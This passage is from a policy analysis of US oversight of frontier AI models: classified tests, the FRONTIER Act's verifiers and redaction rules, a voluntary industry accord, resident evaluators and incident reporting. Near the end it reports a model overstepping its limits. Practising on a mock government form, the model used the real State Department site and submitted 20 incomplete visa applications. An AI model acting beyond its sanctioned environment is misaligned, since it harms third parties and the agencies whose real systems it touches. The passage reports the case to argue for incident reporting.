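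Congress ordered a joint review by inspectors general after the telephone surveillance affair. It could order a similar review of the classified tests, the August framework and the reported halt to CAISI's publications. The review would need inspectors general from several departments, because the Energy Department's inspector general has no authority over the NSA. Inspectors general can audit only what the agencies did, and they have little power over a developer that withheld its best model.

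Inspectors general also have less job security than they used to. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

### Expiry dates

Officials normally classify information for ten years, and most AI models are obsolete within two. A test result could instead become public a fixed time after the model's release, unless an official explained in writing why it still needed protection. A commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, recommended a similar principle in 1997, though with a limit of ten years. Software researchers use much shorter limits. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, which pressures the company to act.

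An expiry date works better for scores and reasons than for test questions, which the NSA may want to reuse, and it would not work at all for Restricted Data. Its weakness is that officials can extend it. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, but two presidents postponed part of the release, and thousands of documents remained partly secret until 2025.

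### A civilian agency in front

Under this design, developers would deal mainly with a civilian office that publishes what it can and brings in the NSA or the nuclear laboratories for the classified parts. The Biden administration tried this in 2024, and Britain does something similar with UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre.

A House committee approved a bill in late June that would write the American office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text published by the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to go further, and in October she proposed continuous testing by both government and independent experts, with guaranteed access for them,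 according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

A civilian office can disclose only what its political superiors allow, as CAISI's staff reportedly found in June. A statute requiring the office to publish its findings could help, because officials could no longer stop publication with a private instruction.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would instead give the NSA the main role. Under his American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, developers would have to give the NSA their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to respond, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If it missed the deadline, developers could go ahead with the release. According to MeriTalk's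 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is right about the clearances. His bill would do more than any voluntary scheme to reduce the government's reliance on what companies choose to hand over, but it would also make the least visible channel compulsory, so it would need one of the checks above.

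### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would assign oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and larger companies would have more duties. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate, and give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff. The table shows where the main information would go.

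| Information | Who would receive it | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk | Everyone | The plan, with permitted redactions |
| Report on each new frontier model | Everyone, with an unredacted copy for the Under Secretary | The report, but later if the first customer is a confidential national security one |
| Verifier's assessment, at least every six months | The developer and the Under Secretary | A summary and a redacted copy |
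| Serious incidents, within 72 hours | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | Nothing directly; anonymised totals would go to Congress from 2028 |
| Risks from a large developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | Nothing |
| Emergency order restricting a model | The developer at once, and four congressional committees within three days | Final orders, with redactions; provisional orders could stay private |

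The reports on internal use could tell officials about dangerous models that a company hasn't released, which a review just before launch can't do. Companies would write the reports themselves, but at the biggest companies a verifier with access to the records could catch a false one.

Companies could black out passages to protect national security, trade secrets or their defences, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. If a federal or state attorney general thought a redaction in a verifier's report was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. Journalists and researchers could not ask for a review. The bill would also exempt what verifiers send to the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act.

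The bill would do little about the classified channels. It gives the NSA no role and would not require officials to publish the August framework or the benchmark's threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so a verifier could overlook the military's use of a model. Notices of emergency orders could include a classified annex, but they would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, not to the intelligence committees, which are best equipped to read one.

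The bill's section on emergency orders responds to the kind of power that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used in June. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give reasons in writing, and a provisional order would normally lapse after 45 days. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on that ground. But an official who, like Lutnick, gave no reason, or who cited export rules, could claim to be acting on some other ground, and a company would have to persuade a court otherwise.

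Supporters have found weaknesses too. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the Act for creating the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and so could choose someone unlikely to object to the Secretary's decisions.

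By December 2026 the bill had not left committee. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, write that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will expire with this Congress in early January, and Trahan would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

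### The defence bill

Congress could also act through the annual defence authorisation bill, which often includes the intelligence agencies' bill. Congress used the previous year's law to create a Pentagon committee on the future of advanced AI, with a report due by 31 January 2027.

The bill for fiscal 2027 had still not passed in late November, with about three weeks left in the session, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026). The public fight over its AI provisions was about chip sales to China, which members of both parties pushed to control more strictly after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Those proposals would not change who gets a clearance or what developers and agencies tell each other. A requirement to report classified tests would fit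 well in the same bill, since the committees that write it oversee the NSA.

### The accord and the resident evaluators

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of safety. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

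The accord's audits would show outsiders little unless the companies published the findings, and press accounts mention no duty to do so. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but they must publish the auditor's opinion, and regulators inspect the auditors. The accord has no comparable rules. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would bar auditors from having a financial stake in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result.

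In his September essay, Dario Amodei made a more promising pledge to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If the evaluators can watch training, they will see the part of a developer's work that classified tests cover least.

Outside evaluators of AI companies can be compared to resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at most operating sites and publishes their reports. It also limits how many years an inspector can stay at one plant, in case they become too close to the people they inspect. These inspectors work for the regulator and have a right to enter, whereas AI companies will decide what evaluators see and can ask them to leave. Evaluators will also need clearances to see a company's classified work, and would then have to stay silent about it. Evaluators without clearances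 may be more useful to the public, as long as they can publish without the company's approval.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force five days after the accord. He gave it 120 days to report, so its deadline is in early February 2027. Its charter allows for an extension and treats industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The report will cover the technology's risks and what responsibility the federal government should have for it, The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reported. It will go to the President, who can publish all, some or none of it.

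The Force is most likely to change how incidents are reported. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model practising on a copy of a government form had found and used the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. Between May and August the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the Force then announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Clayton told a television interviewer that mandatory reporting was under consideration, MeriTalk reported.

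Mandatory reports would make the government less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it would still rely on their accounts of what happened. Under the charter, ideas should rely on existing powers, and Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in 2023 is a precedent for requiring such reports.

The public may see none of the reports. Hoefer writes that the Force put Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in charge of designing the process. His department buys the models whose failures companies would report, so a company that hopes for a Pentagon contract has a reason to play down an incident.

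Aviation regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could take away their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power over pilots. NASA removes the names and puts the reports in a database that anyone can search. A civilian body that neither buys models nor punishes developers could do the same for AI incidents, receiving reports and publishing them without names. Because there are only a few frontier developers, readers would often guess which company was involved, but they would at least know that something had gone wrong.
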